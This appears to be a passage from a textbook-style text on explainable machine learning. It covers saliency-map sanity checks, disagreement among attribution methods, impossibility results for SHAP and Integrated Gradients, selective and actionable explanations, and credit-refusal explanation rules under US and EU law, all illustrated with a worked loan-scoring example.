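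For the loan formula, the derivatives are 2 for income, −3 for debt and 4 for years in the job. They are the same for every applicant and don't depend on a reference. A saliency map that ignored signs would show years in the job as brightest, but that depends partly on units. If the lender recorded income in single pounds or dollars instead of thousands, its derivative would be 0.002. The 12-point penalty doesn't change the derivatives, because a very small change in the applicant's income or debt would not lift it, so a saliency map of this refusal would not show the penalty.

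Later methods modify the gradient:

- Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the value of the pixel.
- Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline, often a black image, to the actual image. It then multiplies the average by the difference between the two. For the original loan formula and the reference applicant, it gives −20, −6 and −16, the same as the Shapley values.
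- SmoothGrad averages the maps of many copies of the image with random noise added.
- Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the network.
- GradCAM uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer, where the image is much coarser, and Guided GradCAM combines the result with guided backpropagation.

### What happens when the model's weights are random

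Everything a network has learned is in its weights. If replacing the weights with random numbers doesn't change an explanation, that explanation can hardly describe what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) used this idea to test the methods above.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" took Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, and reset its weights to random values in 17 stages, from the output layer down to the input. After each stage, the paper redrew the saliency maps and measured how similar they were to the originals. It also ran the test on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and items of clothing.

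When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's layers, the plain gradient and GradCAM maps changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps did not change, however much of the network was randomised. The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient × input depended on the measure. The correlation with the original map dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised if the signs of the attributions were kept, but stayed high if the signs were ignored. In the unsigned maps, a viewer could still make out the bird from the photograph after several stages of randomisation.

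In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks could not do better than chance on new images, since there was no real relationship between images and labels to learn. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the strokes of a handwritten zero as positive evidence. With Integrated Gradients, the signs of the attributions changed but the outline of the digit remained. The researchers thought an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

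Part of the reason is that Integrated Gradients and gradient × input multiply gradients by the image, so the black background of a digit gets zero whatever the weights are, and the digit's shape remains. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model, and found them strikingly similar. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird in a heat map may conclude that the network used the bird, when the map only shows the edges in the image.

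*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the test's results depend on the task. In a photograph with one object, a random network and a trained one may both produce maps that highlight it, because there is nothing else to highlight. The study therefore used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Here, the maps from the plain gradient and guided backpropagation marked the right object and differed visibly from those of a random network. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticizes the original tests for dropping the signs of attributions, and argues that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the weights.

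A failure on one task is therefore not enough to dismiss a method. Passing is also only weak evidence for a method, since a map can change with the weights and still be wrong about what the network does. Developers of new methods still use the test as a minimum requirement. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) reports that its maps, which describe images by wavelets instead of pixels, lose their correlation with the originals as more layers are randomized. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports the same for a network designed to be easier to interpret.

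### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods in their work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most compared which features ranked highest, their order and their signs, but not the attribution values, because they knew LIME and SHAP use different scales.

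Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, the gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. They applied the methods to two tables of data (on criminal defendants and German loan applicants), a collection of news articles and a set of photographs. On the defendants' data, which had only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods disagreed more on the loan data, which had 20 features, and even more on the news articles, where most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words.

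Attribution methods agreed both most and least on images. LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked patches of the photographs with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order. When Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad ranked single pixels, the correlation was 0.001.

Some of this disagreement exists because the methods measure different things. In the original loan formula, the gradient is 2 for income, −3 for debt and 4 for years in the job, while the Shapley values are −20, −6 and −16. By size, the gradient ranks years first, debt second and income last, while the Shapley values rank income first, years second and debt last. Only debt has the same sign in both lists, and the rank correlation is −0.5. Both lists are correct, because the gradient describes the effect of one more unit and the Shapley values describe the distance from a reference applicant.

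The results fit this reading. The gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients, consistently agreed on the tables. So did gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, which multiply by the input or its distance from a baseline. Methods from different groups consistently disagreed. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes further disagreement to how methods treat interactions, such as the 12-point penalty, and correlated features. It divides the data into regions where neither matters much, so the methods agree better within each region.

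Better definitions do not remove every kind of disagreement between attributions. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) examines how a single method's attributions for flood detection in radar images shift when the developer changes how the method hides parts of the image. Attributions can also differ between models that make the same predictions, and *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) traces these differences to the type of model. This casts doubt on the assumption, behind one of the faithfulness tests described earlier, that models that always make the same predictions must reason the same way.

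*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related limit for correlated features. Suppose a lender's data include both monthly salary and annual income. One training run may produce a model that relies on salary, and the next an equally accurate model that relies on annual income. No single ranking of the two features is faithful to both models, so a ranking that stays the same across runs must leave them unranked relative to each other to avoid being wrong about one model. The proof does not depend on the type of model, and the researchers checked it by computer. It concerns rankings meant to hold across retrained models, so an exact attribution for one fixed model remains possible.

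Practitioners have no established way to deal with conflicting attributions. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of attributions that disagreed about the same defendant and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it. In 86% of responses, they relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

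One interviewee saw two explanations of a loan refusal. In one, a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal, and in the other it counted against refusal. He would have trusted the prediction with the first explanation but not the second. However, attributions with opposite signs could both be correct if they were computed against different references. A model's owner can also deliberately make its attributions mislead an auditor.

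### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot generally predict what would happen if a feature changed, although people often read attributions as such predictions.

They consider someone who knows only the attribution and wants to tell two kinds of model apart, for example models in which the score rises with income near the applicant's current income and models in which it falls. This person may use any rule that turns attributions into answers. The rule's sensitivity is the lowest probability with which it detects a model of the falling kind. Its specificity is the lowest probability with which it correctly clears a model of the rising kind. The theorem states that

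specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss already reaches this limit, with a value of 0.5 for both. If a rule detects each falling model with a probability of at least 0.9, then there are some rising models that it correctly reports as not falling with a probability of at most about 0.1.

The theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The attribution method is complete, so that the contributions sum to the output difference.
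- It is also linear. If the model is a sum of separate curves, one per feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own curve.
- The feature can vary continuously around the case, and the reference data include values outside the small range that the person asks about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave in any chosen way within that range and follow straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

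A small change to the loan formula shows why it is true. In the original formula, an income of 30 is worth 60 points and an income of 40 is worth 80, so income's attribution is −20, and another thousand of income adds 2 points. In a second model, the points for income fall from 60 to 56 as income rises from 30 to 32, then climb by 3 per thousand to reach 80 at an income of 40. Income's attribution is again −20, because it must equal the difference in points between incomes of 30 and 40. But here another thousand of income would lower the applicant's score by 2 points. Someone who saw only the −20 could not tell which model the lender uses. The proof constructs such a pair for any two kinds of local behaviour.

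So raising a feature with a positive attribution may not raise the output, and a feature with an attribution of zero may still affect it. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of cancer trials that concluded, from Shapley values near zero, that certain criteria for admitting patients had no effect on a trial's result. Given the theorem, that conclusion needs further support.

Despite the theorem, SHAP's numbers are still correct in that they divide the difference from the reference as the axioms require. The theorem does not apply to linear models, such as the original loan formula, or to methods that are not complete, such as LIME and the plain gradient. The gradient is reliable for small enough changes, although it too can mislead about larger ones.

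Specificity and sensitivity describe the worst case, and attributions may be more reliable on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues addressed this possibility with a proof and an experiment. They proved that for a very simple family of curves with a random coefficient, axⁿ − x, the attribution has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time under certain conditions on the reference. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images, and compared the attributions for 20 cases per network with what happened when they varied a feature directly. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables but were no better than guessing on images, where each feature was a single pixel.

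*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found a similar weakness inside a language model. SHAP gave a rough idea of which internal features mattered, but not of which way they pushed the output. The researchers tested 116 features identified by a sparse autoencoder, comparing the attributions with what happened when they changed each feature directly. For a linear classifier, SHAP and Integrated Gradients had a correlation of 0.26 with the features' measured importance. Their correlation with the direction of the features' effects was −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. The classifier's own weights did better on direction, at 0.41. For a small neural network, SHAP's correlation was 0.28 for importance and again not significant for direction.

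*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls it unsurprising that one number per feature cannot describe a highly non-linear model. It proves that attributions can fail even for very simple functions if some features are correlated, and proposes attributing the output to groups of features instead. The criticism is partly unfair, since the result about axⁿ − x already covers simple models. Grouping does address the 12-point penalty, because it can assign the penalty to income and debt together.

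Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding what the user needs to know and then testing the model for that. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to find out whether a model reacts to a 5% change in any of ten features, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. This assumes that the model's output cannot change too abruptly. Many questions need far fewer runs. For example, to find out whether another thousand of income would have raised the applicant's score, the lender can change that figure in her application and run the model again.

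## What makes an explanation selective

A lender that can run its model as often as it likes will soon have a long list of true statements about one refusal. An applicant who asks why the lender refused her rarely wants every possible answer, so the lender has to choose which statements to give her.

### Complete explanations and "why" questions

A complete explanation of the refusal fits on one line because the loan formula has only three terms. For a large neural network, a complete explanation would list millions of multiplications and additions, and almost nobody could learn anything from it. "Complete" here means showing every step of the calculation, which is stricter than its meaning for attribution methods, where the contributions only have to add up.

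Even the one-line account stops at an arbitrary point, without explaining why debt has a weight of −3 or how the applicant came to owe 12,000. Miller (2018) points out in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* that the causes of physical events can go back to the Big Bang, yet most adults can explain to a child why a bouncing ball eventually stops.

Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science because he thought AI researchers were relying on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is. He concluded that everyday explanations are contrastive, selected and social. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, they expect one or two causes, and they adapt their explanations to the listener. He also found that people prefer causes to statistics. For example, a student who asks why she got 50% in an exam learns little from hearing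 that most of the class got about the same.

In a contrastive question, the event that happened is the fact and the alternative is the foil. The question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" has many possible foils. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that too.

The loan applicant's question is just as ambiguous. She may want to know why the lender refused her instead of accepting her, why it refused her but accepted a colleague, or why it refused her now after accepting her in the past. If the colleague is the successful applicant with an income of 50, a debt of 12 and one year in the job, the answer is income, because the two applications are otherwise identical. The philosopher Peter Lipton's general principle is that to explain why P happened rather than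 Q, we must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. The reference in a Shapley calculation works much like a foil, which is why the attributions for this refusal changed so much from one reference to another.

Lipton showed that "Why P rather than not-P?" amounts to asking for all the causes of P. The foil, or the alternative to P, therefore shortens the answer only if it is specific. People often leave the foil unstated, and Miller suggests comparing with the normal case when it is unclear. For example, a system that warns a patient about glaucoma could compare her with typical people who do not have it.

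Some philosophers deny that every "why" question has a foil. Van Bouwel and Weber argue that people also ask "why" out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world, and that the answer to such a question is an unbroken chain of causes. An engineer who traces a wrong prediction back through the software and training data probably needs such a chain.

### How people choose which causes to mention

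A contrast shortens the list of causes but often leaves several. Miller cites an analysis of a story about a fatal car accident. The story is only a few paragraphs long but contains more than 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant to the accident. People name only a few of these causes and tend to choose them in similar ways. In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) group the most common criteria under relevance, abnormality and changeability.

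Relevance depends on the question and on what the listener already knows. In an experiment by Slugoski and colleagues, participants read a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight. They then explained the assault to someone who supposedly knew about George, about the circumstances of the fight, or about neither. Participants picked causes they thought their listener didn't know about, so their explanations varied with the listener.

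Irrelevant information can weaken an explanation. Tetlock and Boettger told participants that a student studied for either 3 or 31 hours a week, and asked them to predict the student's grades. The predictions became less extreme when the researchers added irrelevant facts. This effect disappeared when researchers in a later study told participants that the facts had been drawn at random. Listeners apparently assume that a speaker mentions things for a reason. If so, a lender that lists 20 features may make the three that matter seem less important.

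Kahneman and Tversky studied abnormality with a story in which Mr Jones drives through a yellow light and dies when a teenager on drugs hits his car with a truck. In one version he has taken an unusual route home, and in another he has left work a little early. Participants completed a sentence beginning "if only" as if they were his relatives, and they tended to undo whichever event was unusual in their version. When they imagined being the teenager's relatives instead, they more often undid what the teenager had done. The same preference for abnormal causes explains why people say that faulty seals, rather than oxygen in the atmosphere, destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The explosion required both, but oxygen is present at every launch.

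People also favour causes that somebody could have controlled. Girotto and colleagues told participants about Mr Bianchi, who comes home late and finds his wife unconscious, and she later dies. He was delayed by a stop at a bar and by three things outside his control, such as unusual traffic. Participants overwhelmingly imagined him not stopping at the bar, wherever the stop came in the sequence. In a study by McCloy and Byrne, where all the causes were voluntary, people more often blamed the ones that seemed inappropriate, such as stopping for a burger.

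Philosophers add necessity and sufficiency to the criteria for selecting a cause. In one example, a beetle grows long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. Lipton argues that temperature is the better explanation because the wings would not have grown without it, whereas either mutation could have replaced the other. Woodward argues that people also prefer a cause that is enough by itself to produce the effect.

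Chockler and Halpern turned a form of necessity into a number:

responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)

N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before changing this cause changed the outcome. If changing the cause alone would have prevented the outcome, N is 0 and the responsibility is 1. In an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado, teams won or lost depending on how accurately their members counted triangles. The responsibility measure predicted how the players assigned responsibility better than the simpler models did.

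### Which feature explains the loan refusal

The lender would name a different feature to explain the loan refusal under each criterion. The feature that contributed most is income, which accounts for 20 of the 42 points between the applicant and the reference applicant. The most abnormal feature, taking the reference applicant as the norm, is her one year in the current job, which is 80% below the norm, while her income is 25% below and her debt 20% above. The feature she can change soon is debt, because she could pay off part of it within months, whereas a raise depends on her employer and more time in the job takes years.

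All three messages would be true, but each could mislead. If the lender mentions only debt, the applicant may think debt was the main reason for the refusal, although it accounts for only 6 of the 42 points. The choice of message also depends on how the lender applies each criterion. If the time borrowers have spent in their jobs varies widely, one year may not be abnormal.

"Changeable" is also ambiguous. The experiments about Mr Bianchi concern control over past events. If the applicant chose to leave her previous job, her short time in the current one was under her control, and people might well name it as the cause, even though she can do nothing about it now. An explanation meant to help her next application has to cite factors she can still change.

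Ranking causes by responsibility would lead to yet another selection. The applicant would have scored 48 with the reference applicant's income alone, and 44 with the reference applicant's five years in the job alone. Either change would have got her the loan, so both features have a responsibility of 1. With the reference applicant's debt alone she would have scored only 34, and adding either of the other changes would make the change in debt unnecessary, so debt has a responsibility of 0. A lender that ranked causes this way would therefore not mention debt, the one feature the applicant can change soon. If the lender required 50 points instead of 40, any two changes would be enough but no single change would, so all three features would have a responsibility of 1/2.

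### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who introduced LIME, later made sufficiency precise with anchors, short rules that are almost always enough to determine an output, whatever the other features are. Two numbers describe an anchor:

- Precision is the share of cases satisfying the rule for which the model gives the same output as in the case to be explained.
- Coverage is the share of all cases that satisfy the rule.

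The developer sets a minimum precision, such as 95%, and the method searches for the rule with the highest coverage that meets it. It starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. For each candidate rule, it generates altered cases that satisfy the conditions, runs the model on them and estimates the precision. It keeps the most promising candidates and generates more cases when the estimates are too close to tell the candidates apart.

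For the loan, consider 27 imaginary applicants, one for each combination of an income of 20, 30 or 40, a debt of 8, 12 or 16, and 1, 3 or 5 years in the job. The formula refuses 15 of them. The refused applicant satisfies each of these rules:

| Rule | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Income at most 30 | 18 of 27 (67%) | 14 of 18 (78%) |
| Income at most 30 and debt at least 12 | 12 of 27 (44%) | 11 of 12 (92%) |
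| Income at most 30, debt at least 12 and at most 3 years in job | 8 of 27 (30%) | 8 of 8 (100%) |

If the lender requires a precision of 90%, the anchor is the rule about income and debt. It leaves out the applicant's short time in the job, although that lowered her score by 16 points relative to the reference applicant. The one exception to the rule is an applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 12 and five years in the job, who scores 44. If the lender requires 95%, it needs the longest rule, which applies to fewer people.

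Unlike an ordinary sentence such as "your income was too low", an anchor shows how often the short explanation holds. However, both figures depend on the cases the developer generates. If most of the imaginary applicants had been in their jobs for five years or more, the rule about income and debt would be less precise.

An anchor doesn't tell the applicant how to get the loan either. Someone with an income of 40, a debt of 16 and one year in the job no longer meets the anchor's income condition, but she scores 36 and the lender still refuses her.

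### Does human explanation justify selective explanation?

Miller's findings suggest an argument for making explanations of models selective:

1. People explain things to each other by giving a few selected causes.
2. This selection helps the listener.
3. People expect explanations of a model to work in the same way.
4. Explanations of a model have the same purpose as explanations between people.

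If all four are true, then explanations of models should be selective as well.

The psychological evidence that people select causes is strong, but it is less clear that the selection helps their listeners. The study of David's grades supports the idea that it does, but people's preferences can also lead them away from the truth. Lombrozo asked participants to explain a patient's symptoms by either one disease or several. Many chose the single disease even when the combination was more likely according to the figures they had, and they preferred the combination only when it was much more likely.

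Kulesza and colleagues tested completeness by giving people song recommendations with explanations that varied in how correct they were and how many of the underlying causes they included. Explanations that were both correct and complete produced the best understanding of the recommender but required more effort from participants. Complete explanations with some errors improved understanding more than correct but incomplete ones, but reduced trust. Participants liked the correct but incomplete explanations least and asked for more clarification. Kulesza and colleagues advise designers to make explanations correct and complete without overwhelming people, though Miller notes that avoiding overwhelming people conflicts with the other two aims. These participants were learning how a system worked in order to correct it, so completeness was more useful to them than to someone who wants to know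 the reason for a single decision.

Miller relies on de Graaf and Malle's argument that because people attribute human-like traits to artificial agents, they will expect human-like explanations from them. This is plausible for a chatbot that answers in sentences, but less so for a credit score on a printed form.

The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that model explanations serve the same purpose as explanations between people. A loan officer who reads an explanation needs to notice when the model is wrong. Lai and colleagues observe that people rarely explain things to help the listener find flaws in the explainer, and they see a possible tension between this aim and human-like explanations. A selection that makes a model's output look sensible could make the model's mistakes harder to notice.

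Selection can also benefit the explainer and harm the listener. Miller says that if a system is meant to generate trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better. A lender might emphasise income because the applicant cannot dispute it, and not mention a debt figure that is out of date. One remedy is to require lenders to state their selection rule in advance, such as always naming the feature that contributed most to the decision when the applicant is compared with the average successful applicant. An auditor could then recompute the selection to check that the lender had followed its rule. The lender could still adopt a convenient rule, but it couldn't choose whichever reason suited it in each case.

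Some selection rules remove information that an auditor needs. If a lender mentions only features that applicants can change, its letters will omit age and sex, even if its model uses both. The usual response is to provide explanations in layers. The applicant first gets a short reason and can ask for the full list of contributions, while the auditor has access to the whole model. Lai and colleagues suggest a similar compromise for the display. A designer can grey out the less relevant features instead of hiding them, or leave the original explanation intact and highlight the relevant parts. They recommend highlighting for debugging and other work where faithfulness is critical.

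### A direct test of selective explanations

When Miller wrote his review, he knew of no study that used people's habits of selection to choose among a model's reasons. Lai and colleagues carried out an early direct test of this approach. People look at a few examples and mark the features they consider relevant, abnormal or changeable. A second, much simpler model learns from these marks and predicts which parts of an ordinary explanation would suit the reader in new cases.

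The criterion for selecting features depends on the reader's task. For a loan officer, Lai and colleagues suggest showing the features the officer considers important for judging risk. An engineer looking for faults would see features the model should not be using, and an applicant would see features she could change. An auditor would see protected features, such as race and gender, and features that correlate with them, such as postcode.

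In the experiments, people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. The researchers trained a language model on only 200 reviews so that it would make mistakes, and it classified 85.2% of the test reviews correctly. LIME then highlighted the ten most important words in each review. The first experiment had 118 participants. One group wrote down the words they considered important in ten sample reviews, and another agreed or disagreed with the words LIME had highlighted. The simple model learned each person's preferences from about 100 words. In 20 new reviews, it greyed out the highlighted words this person would probably find irrelevant. A control group saw LIME's original highlights. The second experiment, with 161 participants, based its selections on the preferences of a panel of similar people, so participants did not have to supply their own.

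Selective explanations improved participants' decisions and reduced over-reliance, meaning they followed the model less often when it was wrong. In both experiments, people who saw selective explanations also felt they understood the model better. Those who chose words themselves found the AI more useful but reported a higher workload. Lai and colleagues attribute some of the benefits to the opportunity to give input, not to selection alone.

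The way the selection works may explain the better decisions. Suppose the model classifies a negative review as positive because of words such as "Friday" and "cinema". If the system greys out both and leaves "dull" and "waste" in colour, the reader sees at once that the review is negative. She can catch the mistake without understanding the model any better, because the selection resembles her own judgement. This also fits the finding that the selected words agreed better with the correct answers. But a loan officer doesn't know in advance who will repay, so a selection based on the officer's beliefs could just repeat them.

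The model was also wrong much more often in the test than usual, because the researchers chose the 20 reviews to balance correct and incorrect predictions. This made over-reliance easier to study, but it may also have favoured the tool, because making people more sceptical helps most when errors are common.

### Comparing six kinds of explanation

Lai and colleagues compared two versions of the same explanation. Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, compared six kinds, only some of which were selective. In 2022 they surveyed 698 people in the United States. Each participant read one of six scenarios about a loan refusal, a late arrival predicted by a driving app, a medical diagnosis or a film recommendation. They then ranked six explanations of the outcome. The table shows how the six kinds might look for the loan applicant:

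| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Complete | Your income of 30,000, debt of 12,000 and one year in your job give a score of 28, and we require 40. |
| Counterfactual | With 4,000 less debt, you would have got the loan. |
| Contrast with others | Another applicant got the loan because she earned 50,000. |
| Contrast over time | You qualified two years ago, when you had been in your previous job for five years. |
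| Similar case, few details | We also refused another applicant with one year in the job. |
| Similar case, full details | We also refused an applicant with an income of 31,000, a debt of 13,000 and one year in the job. |

Across all scenarios, participants rated the complete explanation highest on every measure, including understandability, usefulness and trust. They rated the similar case with few details lowest on all of them, and the counterfactual explanation second lowest on sufficiency and understandability. So people did not generally prefer explanations just because they were selective or contrastive.

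In the loan scenario, a bank refused to lend Jane, a 67-year-old retiree, money to renovate her home. Participants liked the complete explanation less here than participants in other scenarios did, and the counterfactual and the contrast with other applicants were the most popular. Ahn and colleagues suggest that these two kinds are particularly useful when a person either gets something or doesn't. In the driving scenario, a comparison with an earlier journey did about as well as the complete explanation, as did a comparison with other patients in the scenario with an unfavourable diagnosis.

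Participants' comments support the idea that people prefer explanations that cite causes they already believe in. In the loan scenario, 17 comments cited employment and 17 cited income as reasons for preferring an explanation. One participant wrote that "income matters", and another wrote that only unemployment mattered. The explanation people prefer may therefore not be faithful to the model.

The survey measured what people preferred when they read about somebody else's case. They didn't have to make a decision or find a mistake, and the instructions told them that the system was reliable. They saw all six explanations together, which may have favoured the complete one, since they could see what the others left out. But the detailed similar case did badly on trust and usefulness, so detail alone was not enough.

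### Delivery riders and the combination of explanations

A selective explanation can still be hard to follow. *Demystifying AI for the workforce* (Yang, Lu and Cooke, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,107 gig workers that varied whether an explanation was factual or counterfactual, and whether it was local or global. *When AI Becomes Your Boss*, from the Journal of Management Studies, describes the participants as workers from a major food delivery platform in China.

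The South Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo gives four example explanations of a rider's fine for a late delivery. The factual explanation is that the delivery was three minutes late and the rules impose a fine. The counterfactual explanation is that the rider could have avoided the fine by accepting only orders he could complete on time. The local explanation gives the exact delay of 3 minutes and 15 seconds, and the global explanation gives the general rule that late deliveries lead to fines.

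Workers accepted the AI's decisions more readily when the explanation was counterfactual rather than factual, and when it was local rather than global. These effects were smaller when an explanation was both counterfactual and local. Yang and colleagues attribute this to cognitive overload, because workers had to think through an imaginary alternative and take in precise personal data at the same time. A follow-up study with a simpler scenario confirmed the results. In the abstract, Yang and colleagues don't claim that combining the two features made acceptance lower than using neither.

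This result is awkward for lenders, because "with 4,000 less debt, you would have got the loan" is also counterfactual and local. But it may not apply to refused applicants, who can reread a letter at home, while riders often have to take in a message between deliveries. The survey participants who read about Jane liked this kind of explanation.

Selectivity also matters for layered explanations. In Scimex's *AI bosses are creating a new problem for gig workers*, Yang warns that when explanations "are layered indiscriminately", they add to workers' cognitive burden. This is a reason not to show every layer at once, but it is a weaker objection to letting people ask for more detail, since a rider in a hurry could ignore the option and return to it when he wanted to dispute a fine.

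Acceptance is also a doubtful measure of whether an explanation is good for the worker, because a platform benefits when riders accept unfair fines. The Journal of Management Studies article illustrates the problem with Alex, a rider whose rating has dropped. It advises against sending him a message full of figures about his latency and acceptance rate, and recommends telling him to accept his next two orders within 30 seconds to improve his rating. Alex can act on this advice at once, but it doesn't explain why his rating dropped, so he has nothing to check or challenge.

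## What makes an explanation actionable

Whether an explanation is actionable depends on its content, who reads it and what that reader can still decide. The message to Alex, the delivery rider, helps him if he wants a better rating, but not if he thinks the platform has miscounted his deliveries. A refused applicant who can reapply next year can decide what to do about her debt, but a loan officer who must follow the score in every case has nothing to decide, so even a very clear explanation of the score is not actionable for that officer.

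### Four things a reader might do

The applicant may want to improve her position before she applies again, or to contest the refusal. The loan officer has to accept or override the model's advice, and the engineer wants to repair the model. An explanation that helps with one of these tasks may be useless for the others.

Suppose the lender writes, "With 4,000 less debt, you would have got the loan." This is true, because reducing the applicant's debt to 8,000 would raise her score from 28 to exactly 40. If she can pay off 4,000, she knows how to improve her position.

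The same letter may not help her if the lender has made a mistake. Suppose she paid off 4,000 last month and the lender's record is out of date. She now owes 8,000, so her correct score is 40 and the lender should have granted the loan. The letter doesn't include the 12,000 figure the lender used, so she can't spot the error and may pay off another 4,000 unnecessarily. To contest the refusal, she needs to know what data the lender used.

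The letter is of little use to the loan officer or the engineer. Both would get more from an analysis showing that the model wrongly refuses many people who have recently changed jobs. The officer could then look more closely at this applicant, who has been in her job for one year, and the engineer would know where to look for the fault. But the applicant would not learn from the analysis how to get a loan next time, other than by waiting.

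A false explanation can also prompt action. If the letter wrongly said that 2,000 less debt would be enough, the applicant might pay off that amount and reapply with a score of 34, and the lender would refuse her again. Finding changes that are both sufficient and possible for her is a separate problem, known as recourse.

The applicant depends on the lender for all this information, and the lender may prefer to say little. The law could require the lender to give reasons, let her contest the decision, or advise her on what to change.

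### Principal reasons in US credit law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give refused applicants the specific, principal reasons for the refusal or tell them that they can ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough, according to a passage of the regulation quoted on BankersOnline, a website for bankers.

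The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets no fixed number of reasons in its official comments on the regulation (*Comment for 1002.9*), but considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and must include every principal one. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

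The comments describe two acceptable ways of choosing the reasons for a refusal based on a credit score. In both, the lender finds the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average, which can be that of applicants who scored at or just above the minimum or that of all applicants. Lenders may also use other methods that give substantially similar results.

The choice can change the letter. Suppose applicants who only just qualify for the loan have an average income of 32, a debt of 12 and three years in the job, while all applicants together average an income of 36, a debt of 9 and two years in the job:

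| Comparison | Income | Debt | Years in job | Two largest shortfalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who just qualified | −4 | 0 | −8 | Years in job, income |
| All applicants | −12 | −9 | −4 | Income, debt |

Debt is the only feature the applicant can change soon, but a lender that names two reasons would mention it under only one of the two methods. These differences are also the Shapley values for the loan formula when the average applicant is the reference.

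Both methods assume that a model assigns separate points to each factor, as a scorecard does, but an opaque model may not. If the lender's model includes the 12-point penalty for combining a low income with a high debt, the lender must first decide how to divide the penalty between the two. The comments do not specify which attribution method it should use.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) gave guidance on refusal notices for credit decisions based on complex algorithms, and a circular from the following year covered the proper use of the sample forms for these notices. The bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to *Withdrawn Guidance*, a list on its website. The notice from the CFPB (2025) withdrew 67 documents in all, by the count of the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC). According to NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation*, the notice did not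 question the content of any of them. The bureau withdrew them mainly because its policy is now not to issue guidance, and it may reinstate some after a review.

Regulation B and its official comments were not among the withdrawn documents, and the comments were still on the CFPB's website in August 2026. Neither the regulation nor the comments make an exception for complex models, so a lender that cannot tell which factors its model scored would still seem to be breaking the rule, even though there is no longer a circular on the subject.

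Regulation B requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal, but the comments on refusal notices do not require them to reconsider the decision or tell the applicant what would change it. She may be able to work out from "debt" that she owes too much, but not that owing 4,000 less would be enough.

### The right to an explanation in the EU

European law connects explanations more closely with contesting a decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If the GDPR allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, Article 22 gives her the right to have a human intervene, to express her point of view and to contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

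The Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025) interprets that phrase. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as insufficient. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data. The Austrian court that referred the case noted that the information she received showed her credit to be very good, which contradicted the refusal.

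An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought Dun & Bradstreet should disclose the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. He also wanted the company to provide a list of scores covering the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

The Court of Justice instead held that the customer has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used, even if its calculations are complex. Giving her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A complete explanation of an opaque model would therefore be inadequate, but the lender's three-term formula might be enough, because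 most applicants could follow it.

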